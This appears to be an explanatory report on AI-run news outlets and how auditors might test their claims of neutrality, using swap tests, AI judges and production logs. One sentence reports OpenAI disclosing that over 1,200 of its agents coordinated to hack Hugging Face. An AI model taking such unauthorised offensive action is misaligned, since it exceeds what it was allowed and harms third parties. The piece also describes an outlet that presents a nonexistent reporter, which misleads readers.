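# Can autonomous AI news outlets be neutral, and how would anyone verify it?

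## How a news outlet run by AI agents produces a story

An autonomous news outlet is a publication whose artificial intelligence (AI) agents select, write and publish at least some stories without a person reviewing them first. News aggregators have long collected and republished other people's articles automatically, but the newer outlets also use software for parts of the editorial process, such as choosing, researching, writing and checking stories. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026), a feature for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, reports that Jindex.ai, a database of AI projects in journalism built by the Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya, has recorded about 30 of these "AI-native" newsrooms worldwide. The count includes outlets where an editor reads every story, so the number that are autonomous by this definition is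 presumably smaller.

Some of these outlets promise neutral or comprehensive coverage. Readers cannot easily judge that promise from the articles alone, because slant, a consistent tilt towards one political side, can enter well before any agent starts writing.

Most of what outsiders know about the process comes from the people who run it. Kahn interviewed five of them, in Canada, Croatia, Italy and the United States. Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* that Kahn's feature did not include an independent audit of the outlets' accuracy. An AI system drafted Abu-Fadel's own article, and human editors revised it. The set-ups below are therefore operators' accounts of their own systems.

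### The software

Every news outlet run by AI agents uses a language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can write, summarise, classify and answer questions. The model first learns to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions, keeps to a certain tone and handles sensitive subjects in a certain way. An outlet that rents its model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic also gets the behaviour that the company trained into it.

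An agent is a language model set up to carry out a task in several steps, using tools such as web search. The operator is the person or organisation that builds, configures and pays for the outlet. It steers each agent with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that readers normally never see. The prompt might define a good story or list the publications an agent should trust. An AI judge is a language model that scores text on qualities such as newsworthiness or political lean. Outlets can use judges to decide what to publish, and auditors can use them to assess the published stories.

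### From lead to correction

The best-documented story comes from RuntimeWire, a US outlet covering startups and AI that the technologist Ryan Merket founded in May 2026. At Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, OpenAI disclosed that more than 1,200 of its AI agents had communicated with each other to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. RuntimeWire had nobody at the conference but published its story three hours before the magazine WIRED. *When an AI news site breaks a story* (Roush, 2026) quotes WIRED's account, in which Merket noticed an OpenAI executive's post on the social network X and passed the transcript of the live stream to RuntimeWire's agents while the session was still running.

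Someone entered that lead by hand, but RuntimeWire normally gathers leads without supervision, as *How I Built RuntimeWire* (Merket, 2026) describes. Every 30 seconds, a program checks which sources are due for a visit. These include RSS feeds (lists of new articles that websites publish in machine-readable form), web pages and lists of accounts on X. When a post on X opens a longer thread, the program collects up to about 50 posts to give later agents the context. A simple pattern-matching rule guesses a category, such as funding or products, and the item waits in a database.

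Slant can enter a story through the list of sources, which someone has to choose. gentic.news, which runs 17 scheduled agents, describes its sourcing in unusual detail in *Transparency & Trust*. Its staff picked 42 feeds and six X accounts by hand, and its software scans them every six hours. The feeds include technology publications and the blogs of Google and OpenAI, so companies that the site covers also supply some of its leads. Keyword scoring then removes about 70% of the items before any language model reads them.

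A small bias in a filter of that kind can grow when later steps share it. Suppose a general-news outlet collects 1,000 political items a day, 500 that reflect well on one party and 500 that reflect well on its rival, and its filter keeps 300. If the filter keeps 33% of the first group and 27% of the second, perhaps because the keywords match one party's vocabulary slightly better, then 165 items from the first group and 135 from the second remain, a split of 55 to 45. A second step with the same bias widens the split to about 60 to 40, and a third to about 65 to 35. An auditor looking at any one step would find a difference of six percentage points between the rates at which it keeps the two groups.

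Selection comes next. At RuntimeWire, an agent that Merket calls the assignment editor receives up to 25 candidates at a time, after the software has discarded anything older than about 48 hours. When Merket wrote the post, the agent ran on gpt-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller and faster models, under a system prompt that Merket had tuned more heavily than any other. The operator's idea of news enters the process through that prompt. An operator can use one model for selection and another for writing, so an auditor who tests only the writing model will miss the one that selects the stories. The age limit favours events over developments that take weeks to become visible.

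Some operators use fixed rules for part of their story selection. Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news outlet published by the software developer Emilio Salmeri, has a public editorial charter that excludes all crime and court reporting and bans medical advice and dosage information. Salmeri says such rules limit harm where the publisher's responsibility is greatest, and they do. But they also change readers' picture of the country. Parties that campaign on crime lose a subject, as do parties whose politicians are on trial, and which of them loses more varies from month to month.

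For the Black Hat story, Merket, not an agent, decided that the disclosure was newsworthy and that the public record was strong enough to support an article. The agents did the research, cross-referencing the speakers, official materials and existing incident records. Research introduces slant through the choice of what counts as confirmation. Official documents are quick to find and easy to cite, and an agent that treats them as settling a question will lean towards whoever issued them.

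An agent then writes the draft. The model's later training and the operator's instructions on tone both shape choices that any newsroom has to make, such as which fact goes in the headline, whether a politician "said" or "claimed" something, and whose reply comes last. If the model tends to use loaded verbs, they can appear in every article the outlet publishes, whereas a human reporter with the same habit affects only that reporter's stories.

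Checks before publication mostly concern facts and form. Merket told Kahn that RuntimeWire holds a story if the evidence is thin or if the agents cannot verify the account or attribute a central fact. Redazione Zero runs separate AI verifiers that can block an article. At The Machine Herald, another automated outlet, software counts the sources, tests the web addresses and confirms that the submission's digital signature and hash (a short code computed from the text, which changes if anyone alters it) are intact. A "Chief Editor AI" then reviews quality and attribution. These checks would catch an invented quotation or a dead link, but a story could pass them with five working links that all lead to the same side of a dispute.

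The first version of the Black Hat article went live roughly six minutes after Merket supplied the transcript. Merket credits this speed to reporting infrastructure that existed before the news arrived, so any slant in its source lists and prompts was also there before the story. RuntimeWire's software tags each approved story, links it to the companies and people involved, and puts it online at once or in a queue. The system also produces videos, podcast episodes and an email recap. Choices about where stories appear affect their prominence, so an outlet with even-handed articles could still be slanted if it put one party's troubles in the email and left the other's only on the website.

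The last step is correction. Readers of Redazione Zero can challenge an article and receive a response within 48 hours, and Salmeri makes the final decision. The Machine Herald never modifies an article after publication. It publishes each correction as a new article that refers to the original, so an auditor can at least find the error. Both systems depend on someone noticing the mistake. If one party's supporters complain more than the other's, the outlet will tend to correct the mistakes that hurt that party and leave the rest uncorrected.

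### How much a person does

The outlets differ most in where they involve a human. At *Journal Métro*, in Montreal, editor-in-chief Olivier Robichaud is the only human hire and verifies every AI-generated draft before it is published, Abu-Fadel reports. *Journal Métro* therefore falls outside the definition of an autonomous outlet, but it is a useful comparison. Robichaud can remove a loaded word or a doubtful claim, but an editor who works from finished drafts sees much less of the stories that were never drafted. This kind of review is therefore better at catching bias in wording than bias in which stories are chosen.

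Tucson Daily Brief, in Arizona, divides the work by risk. Its software automatically publishes routine items from RSS feeds, while founder Nicholas De Leon edits and fact-checks every town hall report that the outlet's "live AI reporter" drafts. De Leon considers those drafts about 90% ready for publication. This division makes sense for accuracy but is less reassuring for neutrality, because the software makes many small choices about whose announcements to pass on, and nobody reviews each one.

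RuntimeWire is harder to classify, and outside descriptions of its human oversight vary. Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists* reports "at least some degree of human editorial oversight". Ingram writes in *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI* that the outlet publishes many of its articles automatically or with minimal oversight. Forward Future's *What if agentic AI is better at the news than humans* puts the output at nearly 2,000 articles since May, many with no human intervention, at a running cost of roughly $100 a day, not counting the labor of Merket, who reports working 14 to 16 hours a day. These accounts are compatible because Merket sets the priorities, decides what the system may publish automatically, puts a personal byline on every story and steps in when something big turns up. A person chose the widely covered Black Hat story,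 so it is a poor guide to the typical RuntimeWire article.

The Croatian outlet Moj Kraj filters its stories after writing them. It covers more than 124 localities from over 2,000 sources and produces roughly 100 drafts a day. The developer, Tihomir Jauk, scores the drafts on several factors, including neutrality, and only 20 to 30 score high enough to be published. Spread evenly, that would give each locality one story every four to six days, so a small bias in the scoring could determine whether a town reads about its mayor's new school or its mayor's unpaid bills that week.

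Redazione Zero is the most autonomous outlet in Kahn's feature. Each morning two agents, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, gather news independently, and automated checks filter the results. The system then selects and writes stories under the charter, the verifiers check them, and a final AI editor writes an editorial explaining the day's choices. Salmeri sets the rules and safeguards but does not select, review or approve anything before publication. Using two companies' models helps guard against the quirks of either one but does little about a bias they share. The editorial gives readers an explanation, but it is weak evidence for an auditor because a language model can write a plausible reason for a choice even if that reason didn't influence it.

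All the outlets in the feature label their AI-generated work, but not every AI outlet does. *Anche a Ferrara la giornalista virtuale che firma le notizie*, published by the Ferrara news site estense.com in July 2026, describes a portal that publishes news without human journalists and presents a nonexistent person, "Martina Fogli", as its local correspondent. The Italian journalists' federation, Fnsi, complained to the communications regulator, Agcom. Readers who don't know that a machine wrote a story have no reason to ask how the machine was configured.

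### What operators claim about neutrality

Operators often claim neutrality indirectly, by pointing to a feature of their process. AutoPress' *The Future of Automated News* (2026) states: "We prioritize source diversity to ensure a comprehensive view of breaking events." The system checks global wire services every 30 minutes, then looks for stories that are gaining momentum. But a wide range of sources helps only if story selection preserves it, and selecting by momentum favours stories that are already attracting attention.

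gentic.news similarly assures readers that its staff "manually selected" each source "for reliability and relevance". The staff probably did choose carefully, but two careful people with different politics would draw up different lists of reliable sources.

Moj Kraj comes closest to measuring neutrality, but its neutrality score is only one of several factors. Depending on how Jauk combines them, a one-sided draft that does very well on the others might still clear the threshold. The score also applies to one draft at a time. Thirty carefully worded articles on thirty scandals would each deserve a good score, but the front page would still be slanted if all the scandals involved the same party.

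## Deciding what "neutral" means before testing for it

An outlet that publishes carefully worded articles only about one party's scandals is neutral in its wording but slanted in its choice of stories. Before testing for neutrality, an auditor therefore has to determine which kind the operator is claiming and what observation would prove the claim false.

### Five things the word can mean

In 1983 the Swedish political scientist Jörgen Westerståhl published a scheme that divides objectivity into factuality, meaning truth and relevance, and impartiality, meaning balance and neutral presentation. Its parts had already been used in eight large studies of news coverage. Researchers can check published articles for these qualities, for instance by counting errors or measuring the space each side receives. Westerståhl concluded that the criteria also needed a theory of which news is significant.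 Without one, an outlet could report trivia accurately, with balance and in neutral language, while ignoring a war.

Accuracy, balance and neutral wording all come from this scheme. An audit of an AI outlet needs two more senses of "neutral": treating similar cases alike, and being independent of interested parties.

An outlet is accurate if its statements are true and its quotations match what people said. One false statement disproves a claim to be error-free, but it is weak evidence of slant, since mistakes can hurt every side alike. A pattern of errors that favor one side is stronger evidence. Suppose an outlet writes equally often about two parties, and an auditor finds 20 errors, 15 of which favor the same party. If each error were equally likely to favor either party, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. An accurate article can also be slanted by omission,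 for example if it lists a minister's five achievements but leaves out a criminal charge against the minister.

Balance means giving the sides of a dispute a hearing, but people use the word for two different rules. Equal balance gives each side about the same space, while proportional balance gives each side space in line with its support, whether among experts, voters or published sources. An auditor can refute a claim to either by counting the words or quotations on each side, but only once the operator has chosen a rule, because an article that passes under one will often fail under the other. Equal balance also favours people with familiar ideas, because a new and complex idea takes longer to explain, as *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) notes in a footnote.

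Neutral wording describes events without approving or disapproving of them. Loaded terms count against an outlet's claim to neutrality, as does routinely writing that one party's politicians "said" things while their rivals "claimed" them. Bland wording can also be slanted. In *A Test of the News* (2023), the American reporter Wesley Lowery objects to the phrase "officer-involved shooting", which omits who shot whom. An auditor should also look for wording that sounds calm because it leaves out facts.

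Even treatment means handling like cases alike. To show that an outlet fails this standard, an auditor needs two cases that match in every relevant respect but that the outlet handled differently. Published articles rarely supply such a pair, because no two scandals involve the same sums, evidence and people, so an operator can always point to a difference. A swap test creates the pair by changing a detail of one input that should make no difference, such as a politician's party, and checking whether the output changes. An AI agent can write both versions without remembering the first, which a human reporter could not do.

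Suppose the auditor gives a writing agent the same report of a politician's disputed expenses bill 100 times, naming the governing party in 50 runs and the opposition in the other 50. The agent writes that the politician "claimed" to be innocent in 30 of the first 50 runs and 18 of the second. If the party made no difference, a gap that large (24 percentage points) would occur by chance only about once in 60 attempts. The auditor would have learned very little from a single run of each version, because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

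Swap tests detect only differences linked to the detail the auditor changed, so a system that is equally unfair to every politician will pass. The detail also has to actually be irrelevant. If a party that has opposed tax cuts for 20 years proposes one, the reversal is news, and an agent that gives the story more prominence after the swap may be doing its job. The auditor also has to be able to run the outlet's agents, or a close copy of them.

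Independence means that nobody with a stake in a story shaped it. An undisclosed payment or an instruction from an owner would refute a claim of independence, and coverage that keeps repeating an interested party's errors would count heavily against it. Lowery recalls that about a century ago Walter Lippmann and Charles Merz studied the New York Times's coverage of the Russian Revolution and found that the paper had reported at least 91 times that the Bolshevik regime was about to collapse. They blamed journalists who believed most of what they heard from the US State Department and supporters of the old regime because they wanted it to be true.

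Some AI outlets have a newer kind of tie to the companies they cover. RuntimeWire covers OpenAI, and an OpenAI model was choosing its stories when Merket described the system. This doesn't prove that the coverage is biased, but it is a good reason to swap company names as well as party names when testing for bias.

### The objectivity norm and its critics

Journalists were arguing about neutrality long before AI. Jack Fuller points out in *News Values* that most American newspapers were propagandists until well into the twentieth century. Most readers probably chose a paper for its slant. The norm that replaced open partisanship combines several senses of neutrality. In *The Objectivity Norm in American Journalism*, the historian Michael Schudson defines it as requiring reporters to separate facts from values, keep a cool tone and represent each leading side of a controversy fairly.

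The sociologist Gaye Tuchman argued in *La objetividad como ritual estratégico*, the Spanish translation of a 1972 article, that calling their work objective helps protect reporters, who face deadlines, possible libel suits and reprimands from their bosses. Reporters can defend a story's content only by appealing to news judgment, but they can always cite procedures, such as quoting other people instead of offering an opinion. Tuchman called this a strategic ritual. Operators of AI outlets do something similar when they answer questions about slant by describing how many sources they scan and how often. These procedures may be worthwhile, but an outlet could follow them and still have almost any slant.

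Research on climate reporting undermined the idea that balance keeps readers well informed. Boykoff and Boykoff drew a random sample of 636 from the 3,543 news stories on global warming that four leading US newspapers printed between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that dealt with its causes, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it. Another 35% presented both views but stressed the human contribution, which was closest to what scientists were saying. Reporters who followed the norm of balance could still leave readers thinking that scientists were evenly split. Boykoff and Boykoff note that balance appeals to journalists partly because those who lack the time or expertise to check a claim can quote its opponent instead. An AI agent told to find two opposing sources, with no way of weighing them, would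 repeat this mistake in every article.

Newspapers have changed since then. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister et al., 2021), which shares an author with the earlier study, coded 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 by newspapers in five countries. Of the 2,662 relevant to the causes of climate change, 90% represented the science accurately and about 6% gave false balance. The sample included letters and editorials, which the earlier study left out, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

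The 2004 paper also has critics who accept much of its evidence. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) agrees that reporters mischaracterised the science but objects that the 2004 paper mixes up what the science says with what people ought to do about it. Boykoff and Boykoff counted 78% of policy stories as biased because they gave roughly equal attention to cautious and urgent, voluntary and mandatory measures. The objection is a good one, because agreement among scientists can settle whether emissions warm the planet but not how much people should pay to cut them. Balance between political positions is defensible on the second question.

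Pielke argues in *Climate Journalism Is Broken* that the "balance as bias" thesis was so successful that it drove differences of opinion out of climate coverage. Whether or not he is right, proportional balance requires someone to decide which questions are settled. The operator of an autonomous outlet can make that decision in a system prompt, or unknowingly leave it to the model.

Jay Rosen, who teaches journalism at New York University, objects to the voice of objective reporting. He wrote in PressThink's *What I Think I Know About Journalism* (2011) that the profession went awry when it began to adopt the "View from Nowhere". *Beyond Objectivity* (Downie and Heyward, 2023) quotes his explanation that journalists try to win belief by denying that they have any point of view or starting point. An AI outlet can make that denial sound more convincing because there may be no reporter whose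 background a reader could look up, but its sources, prompts and model still give it a starting point.

In a New York Times essay quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Objectivity isn’t a magic wand* (2020), Lowery wrote that the mainstream press had let almost exclusively white reporters decide what counted as objective truth. Downie and Heyward heard similar criticisms in more than 75 interviews with news leaders, journalists and other experts. Kathleen Carroll, a former executive editor of the Associated Press, had stopped using the word "objectivity" in the 1970s and asked, "It's objective by whose standards?" Downie and Heyward concluded that newsrooms should replace objectivity with new standards.

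This criticism also applies to AI outlets. Language models learn partly from the archives of the press that Lowery describes, so an agent writing in an ordinary newspaper style may repeat assumptions that nobody at the outlet chose. And if all the people auditing the articles share a background, they may all miss the same slant.

### Objectivity as a method

Defenders of the norm reply that the critics are describing bad practice. Streckfuss (1990) traced the idea's origins and found that its advocates in the 1920s believed people cannot be objective, and proposed that journalism submit to the rigours of scientific method to compensate. On this view objectivity is a discipline, which reporters can practise or fail to practise whether or not they have strong opinions. Downie and Heyward quote Joseph Kahn, the executive editor of the New York Times, taking a similar position. He accepts that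 perfect neutrality does not exist and that "both sides" framing can mislead, but wants the process of reporting to be objective and transparent.

Other defenders worry about what would replace the norm. Reason's *Journalists Abandoning 'Objectivity' for 'Moral Clarity'*, a reply to Lowery's essay, predicted that the change would make journalism less accurate.

Much of the quarrel is about the word "objectivity". Six years after the essay, Lowery says in Mosaic Theory's *On journalistic "objectivity"* that it endorsed objectivity and that critics misread it. Lowery objects that newsrooms confuse objectivity with neutrality. If it is raining, an article should not leave readers neutral about whether the ground is wet. Leonard Downie (2023), in *Newsrooms that move beyond ‘objectivity’ can build trust*, rejects the term but describes accuracy, fairness and nonpartisanship as goals from his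 long career at the Washington Post. Poynter (2023) reviewed that year's long essays for and against the norm and asked whether there was really a debate.

Lowery and the historian David Greenberg disagree about whether the audience should judge objectivity. Lowery reports that Greenberg sees two components in objectivity, a methodical process and a product that the audience will perceive as truthful. Lowery rejects the second because newsrooms have tended to imagine that audience as white. An auditor has another reason to be wary of it, since partisans on opposing sides often see the same report as biased against them.

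Objectivity as a method suits AI outlets well. An auditor can't inspect a reporter's state of mind, and checking a method doesn't require deciding whether a language model has one. An operator can keep a production log of what each agent searched for, read, rejected, wrote and changed, and an outsider with access could follow the steps and repeat some of them.

A method that judges stories one at a time, as Moj Kraj's neutrality score does, can miss a slant in the coverage as a whole. A 2012 commentary from the Shorenstein Center, a media research centre at Harvard, raises this problem with media ethicist Stephen Ward's "pragmatic objectivity", which judges reporting by its factual basis, coherence and openness to rational debate. In the commentary's example, thousands of individual stories about Monica Lewinsky might have met all three standards while the volume and monotony of the coverage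 still let the audience down. An outlet that publishes automatically can reach that volume much faster.

### Two standards in use

Under the Broadcasting Code, enforced by the regulator Ofcom, broadcasters in the United Kingdom must present news with "due impartiality". Impartiality means not favouring one side over another, and "due" means appropriate to the subject, the type of programme and what the audience is likely to expect. Broadcasters don't have to give every view equal time, and on some subjects they can achieve impartiality over a series of programmes instead of within each one. For major political controversies, the code calls for a wide range of significant views, each with due weight. The code covers licensed television and radio, so it doesn't apply to an AI outlet that publishes text on a website, although the operator could adopt the same standard voluntarily.

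Under Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, articles should fairly represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to each view's prominence in those sources. A view's popularity among the public or Wikipedia's editors doesn't count.

Both standards reject automatic equal time, but they differ in how views are weighed. A broadcaster's editor judges what is due, and Ofcom may later disagree. A Wikipedia editor has to cite published sources that anyone can consult, which makes the result easier to check. But editors can then disagree about which sources are reliable, and an operator's own slant can affect that choice. The Wikipedia standard is also hard to apply to breaking news, because there may be very few published sources in the first hours after an event.

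*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) defined neutrality through eight conditions, such as presenting all significant viewpoints proportionately, separating facts from opinions and avoiding judgemental language. These conditions went into the prompt for four AI judges, which rated articles about 1,394 politicians who had served in government. Each judge rated every politician's articles in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI generates with its language model Grok. The five-point scale ran from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour.

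All four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia more biased than Wikipedia. But they disagreed widely about how many articles were neutral. DeepSeek's model rated 87% of them neutral, and Anthropic's Claude 25%. When the researchers removed the definition from the prompt and repeated the exercise on 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. They reasonably took this as evidence that their definition had not favoured Wikipedia. It could also mean that each judge already had its own threshold for bias, and that the definition's eight conditions did little to change it.

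The eight conditions apply to one article at a time, so Vlahos and colleagues checked separately for a slant across articles. They used experts' ratings of political parties to test whether a politician's ideology predicted how favourably the article portrayed that politician. They estimated that ideology explained 22% of the variation in favourability for Grokipedia and 6% for Wikipedia. This is weaker evidence about even treatment than a swap test would give, because politicians with different beliefs also have different records, and some records deserve less favourable coverage.

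### Is full neutrality impossible?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI system can be fully neutral, by which they mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others. If they are right, any AI outlet that claims to be completely unbiased is wrong, and an auditor could conclude this without reading its articles.

Their case is partly philosophical. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. Moving to the political centre doesn't help, because the centre is a position like any other. Staying silent doesn't either, because inaction tends to favour the stronger side. Nobody can confirm that a system is neutral, since the consequences of an action are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. The rest of their case is technical. Developers train models on data and human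 feedback that contain biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular answer.

These arguments rule out neutrality of effect. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), a paper on conflicting ideals in responsible AI, recounts that the political philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and called only the last "undoubtedly impossible". No news outlet can promise to leave every party's fortunes unchanged, because an accurate story about a bribe hurts the party of whoever took it.

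These arguments are weaker against the other senses of neutrality. The point about the centre defeats an outlet that calls itself neutral because it is moderate, but a swap test does not depend on a centre. Hidden intentions matter little when the claim is about what the system publishes. The danger of silence is a reason to examine which stories an outlet leaves out. Neutrality does rest on values, but Fisher and colleagues accept that some forms of it may be possible for people who share values such as tolerance, and an operator can state those values openly. The technical argument shows that a difference of exactly zero is unattainable, but an auditor can use an equivalence test to check whether the difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

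Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. This is in tension with their claim that nobody can evaluate neutrality, because judging which system comes closer requires some way to evaluate it. The proposals make more sense as separate standards, each with its own test.

Four of the eight approaches apply to a single answer. The system can refuse, give related information without answering, present all reasonable viewpoints, or label its answer as biased. Three apply to a whole system: treating all users and topics uniformly, mirroring each user's own bias, and publishing what is known about the system's biases. The eighth relies on a market with many differently biased systems.

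Several of these work differently when the system is a news outlet. A user knows when a chatbot refuses a question, but readers may never notice that an outlet declined to cover a story. Fisher and colleagues warn that refusing only one side's questions can bias the system as a whole, and a one-sided choice of stories would do the same. An outlet that mirrored each reader's politics would publish a different partisan edition for each reader, and it would fail any swap test that changed the reader.

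Uniform treatment is the most useful of the eight for an audit. Fisher and colleagues write it as M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L), meaning that system M should respond to input x in about the same way whether the accompanying details are K or L. A swap test checks this condition. In one of their examples, a system should tell people where to register to vote whether they live in a liberal or a conservative state. In the other, a system that expresses a feeling about Trump should express a similar one about Obama. The voting example works because both users need the same kind of help. But the presidents did different things in office, so expressing identical sentiment about them might itself be uneven treatment. Fisher and colleagues also point out that a uniform system can still give biased answers, as long as the bias is the same each time.

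The experiment by Fisher and colleagues shows how much a test of neutrality depends on deciding beforehand which questions are open. They put several kinds of political question to chatbots of the time and chose in advance how a system should handle each kind. They wanted a range of views on matters of political opinion and a straight answer to questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a range of views on 99.3% of the opinion questions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on 68.8% of the human rights questions, which the researchers treated as excessive caution. Someone who considers those rights open to debate could have called the same answers neutral. The researchers describe their choices as subjective, and an operator who writes a prompt telling an agent when to present both sides makes the same kind of choice.

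### One tax cut, six headlines

In this invented example, a finance minister announces an income tax cut costing £10 billion a year and says it will pay for itself through economic growth. Of 40 economists surveyed, 34 disagree, four are unsure and two agree. The official forecaster expects growth to bring back £3 billion of the £10 billion. A news outlet would write a different article about this under each sense of "neutral".

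| Sense of "neutral" | Headline | What the article does |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Tax cut will recover £3bn of its £10bn cost, forecaster says | Opens with the best available estimate and sets the minister's claim against it |
| Equal balance | Minister and economists clash over tax cut | Gives 200 words to each side |
| Proportional balance | Most economists reject minister's tax claim | Divides 400 words in line with the survey: 340 against, 40 unsure, 20 in favour |
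| Neutral wording | Minister says tax cut will pay for itself | Uses "said" for everyone and avoids both "tax relief" and "giveaway" |
| Even treatment | Whatever form the outlet used for the opposition's last disputed costing | Puts the experts' verdict in the same position and at the same length as before |
| Independence | Forecaster and minister disagree on cost of tax cut | Uses figures from outside the ministry and discloses that one of the two supportive economists advises the minister |

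The fourth headline is true and calm, but it will probably mislead anyone who reads no further. Equal balance repeats the mistake of the old climate coverage by making a split of 34 to two look even. Strict proportion doesn't work either, because twenty words are too few to explain how lower taxes might raise tax receipts by leading people to work and invest more. Without that argument, a reader cannot understand what the 34 economists are rejecting. It would be better to explain the minister's reasoning properly and then report the survey's result.

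Proportional coverage also suits only part of the story. How much revenue the cut will bring back is a question for forecasters, so the article should reflect the weight of expert opinion. Whether the cut is worth the remaining £7 billion depends on what people want from their government. The survey gives economists no special authority over that, so the parties' positions deserve more equal coverage. A single article may need both rules, and an operator who tells an agent only to "be balanced" leaves the model to decide where each applies.

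An auditor cannot judge even treatment from this article alone. To test for it, the auditor keeps the tax cut, the survey and the forecast, changes only the minister's party, and runs the agent many times with each version. Comparing the article with coverage of an opposition promise, say that free childcare will pay for itself, would be less reliable because the evidence on childcare may be better or worse than the evidence on tax. If "Most economists reject minister's tax claim" appears in 45 of 50 runs for one party and 25 of 50 for the other, the outlet fails the test, whichever headline is better. An agent that wrote "Minister says tax cut will pay for itself" in all 100 runs would pass, even though it would mislead both parties' supporters equally.

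## Getting access to instructions, logs and ownership

An auditor who wants to run the tax story 100 times, changing only the minister's party, needs the outlet's agents or something close to them. Most auditors will have much less access. The operator usually decides what outsiders can see, and that limits which claims of neutrality they can test.

### Three levels of access

With published articles alone, an auditor can check facts and quotations, count the space each side gets and look for loaded verbs. Story choice is much harder to judge, because the articles don't show what the outlet turned down. Ingram reports Merket's figures for RuntimeWire, which published 1,627 stories in 11 weeks, or 2.3% of the 71,796 that its system had produced. A reader of the site sees only that 2.3% and has to guess at the rest from other outlets' coverage.

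Outlets can also remove published articles. Merket told WIRED that RuntimeWire had retracted scoops on startups because the companies asked, as a favour from one founder to another and not because the stories were wrong. These retractions bear directly on the outlet's independence, but an auditor who arrived a week later would not have known to ask about them.

Some operators also disclose their system prompts, models or source lists. An auditor can use these to build a copy of the outlet and run swap tests on it. The copy will be approximate, since the operator may have left out a search tool or a setting, and the web pages that the agents read will have changed. If the copy favours one party, the operator can respond by running the same test on the real system. If the copy passes, the result is reliable only to the extent that the disclosure is accurate and complete.

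Full production logs and system prompts show an auditor what the agents rejected and allow swap tests on the system itself. The logs can still be incomplete, because a search tool may drop some publications before the agent sees any results. An auditor should treat an agent's stated reason for a choice as cautiously in a log as in a published editorial.

| Sense of "neutral" | Published articles only | Plus disclosed instructions and sources | Full logs and system prompts |
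|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Testable against public records | Also reveals unreliable sources | Also reveals whether an agent had read the correct figure |
| Balance | Testable once the operator has chosen a rule | Also reveals whether the prompt contains that rule | Also reveals which views the agent found and left out |
| Neutral wording | Testable | Also reveals any instructions on tone | Also reveals which step introduced a loaded word |
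| Even treatment | Only rough comparisons between similar stories | Swap tests on a copy | Swap tests on the real system |
| Independence | Only ties that the articles happen to expose | Only ties that the operator admits | Instructions from interested parties, but not payments |

No column covers payments because who owns an outlet is a separate question from how it makes its stories. Columbia Journalism Review describes Restoration News, a site whose human reporters file freedom of information requests as other reporters do. Restoration of America, a right-wing nonprofit that took in more than $75 million in 2024, funds it directly. Someone could read every draft and email in that newsroom and still miss this funding, the most important fact about the site.

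### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026, a reporter named Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy advocacy group Encode, for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. The email gave the title of the finished article, described the subject in loaded terms and offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded it to Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a nonprofit that investigates AI companies and publishes the site Model Republic.

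Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* describes the site behind the email, The Wire by Acutus. It launched on December 29, 2025 and published 94 articles in under four months, on subjects including AI policy, Senate races, drug pricing and cryptocurrency. It had no masthead, no bylines and no named editors or owner. It called its work "independent reporting" and offered it free to other publishers. In a file intended for AI systems, the site promised a "strict zero-hallucination editorial standard".

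Johnston first ran the 94 articles through Pangram, an AI-text detector trained on large numbers of human and machine-written texts to tell them apart. It classed 69% of the articles as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated, and the remaining three as human-written. Johnston accepts the company's claim that its detector almost never flags human writing, but the finding would hold even if the detector were much less accurate. If people had written all 94 articles and Pangram wrongly flagged 10% of human writing, it would have flagged about nine articles, not 91. An error on that scale would need a common cause, such as a stiff house style that the detector misclassified as machine writing.

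A verdict on one text, such as Chen's email, is weaker. Suppose AI writes one in 20 of the press enquiries an organisation receives, and a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Of 2,000 enquiries, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 19, so a person would have written one in six of the flagged emails. The label "partly AI-generated" is even harder to interpret, because it could mean that an editor reworked a machine draft or that a reporter ran their own draft through a grammar tool. A detector also doesn't measure slant. It would presumably flag most of RuntimeWire's stories too, and RuntimeWire says openly that agents write them.

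The site's own data were better evidence. The code that Acutus sent to every visitor's browser included parts of its editorial dashboard, with a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a field for background information for the AI to use in the story. A public web address returned the whole story database, along with a record of how software had reviewed each article. The software flagged problems and proposed corrections, and a user apparently accepted or rejected them. For half the articles, no more than 44 seconds passed between the first decision and the last, and publication typically followed ten seconds later. Of the 94 articles, 42 still had the overall status "needs_revision" when they were published.

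Some of this might be innocent, since an editor might have read the draft closely before dealing with the first flag, and the status might not have updated after the corrections. But it is hard to see how anyone could check quotations against their sources at that speed, article after article. The review also had little to do with neutrality. Its categories covered style, quotations, sources and facts, plus an unexplained score called "acutus".

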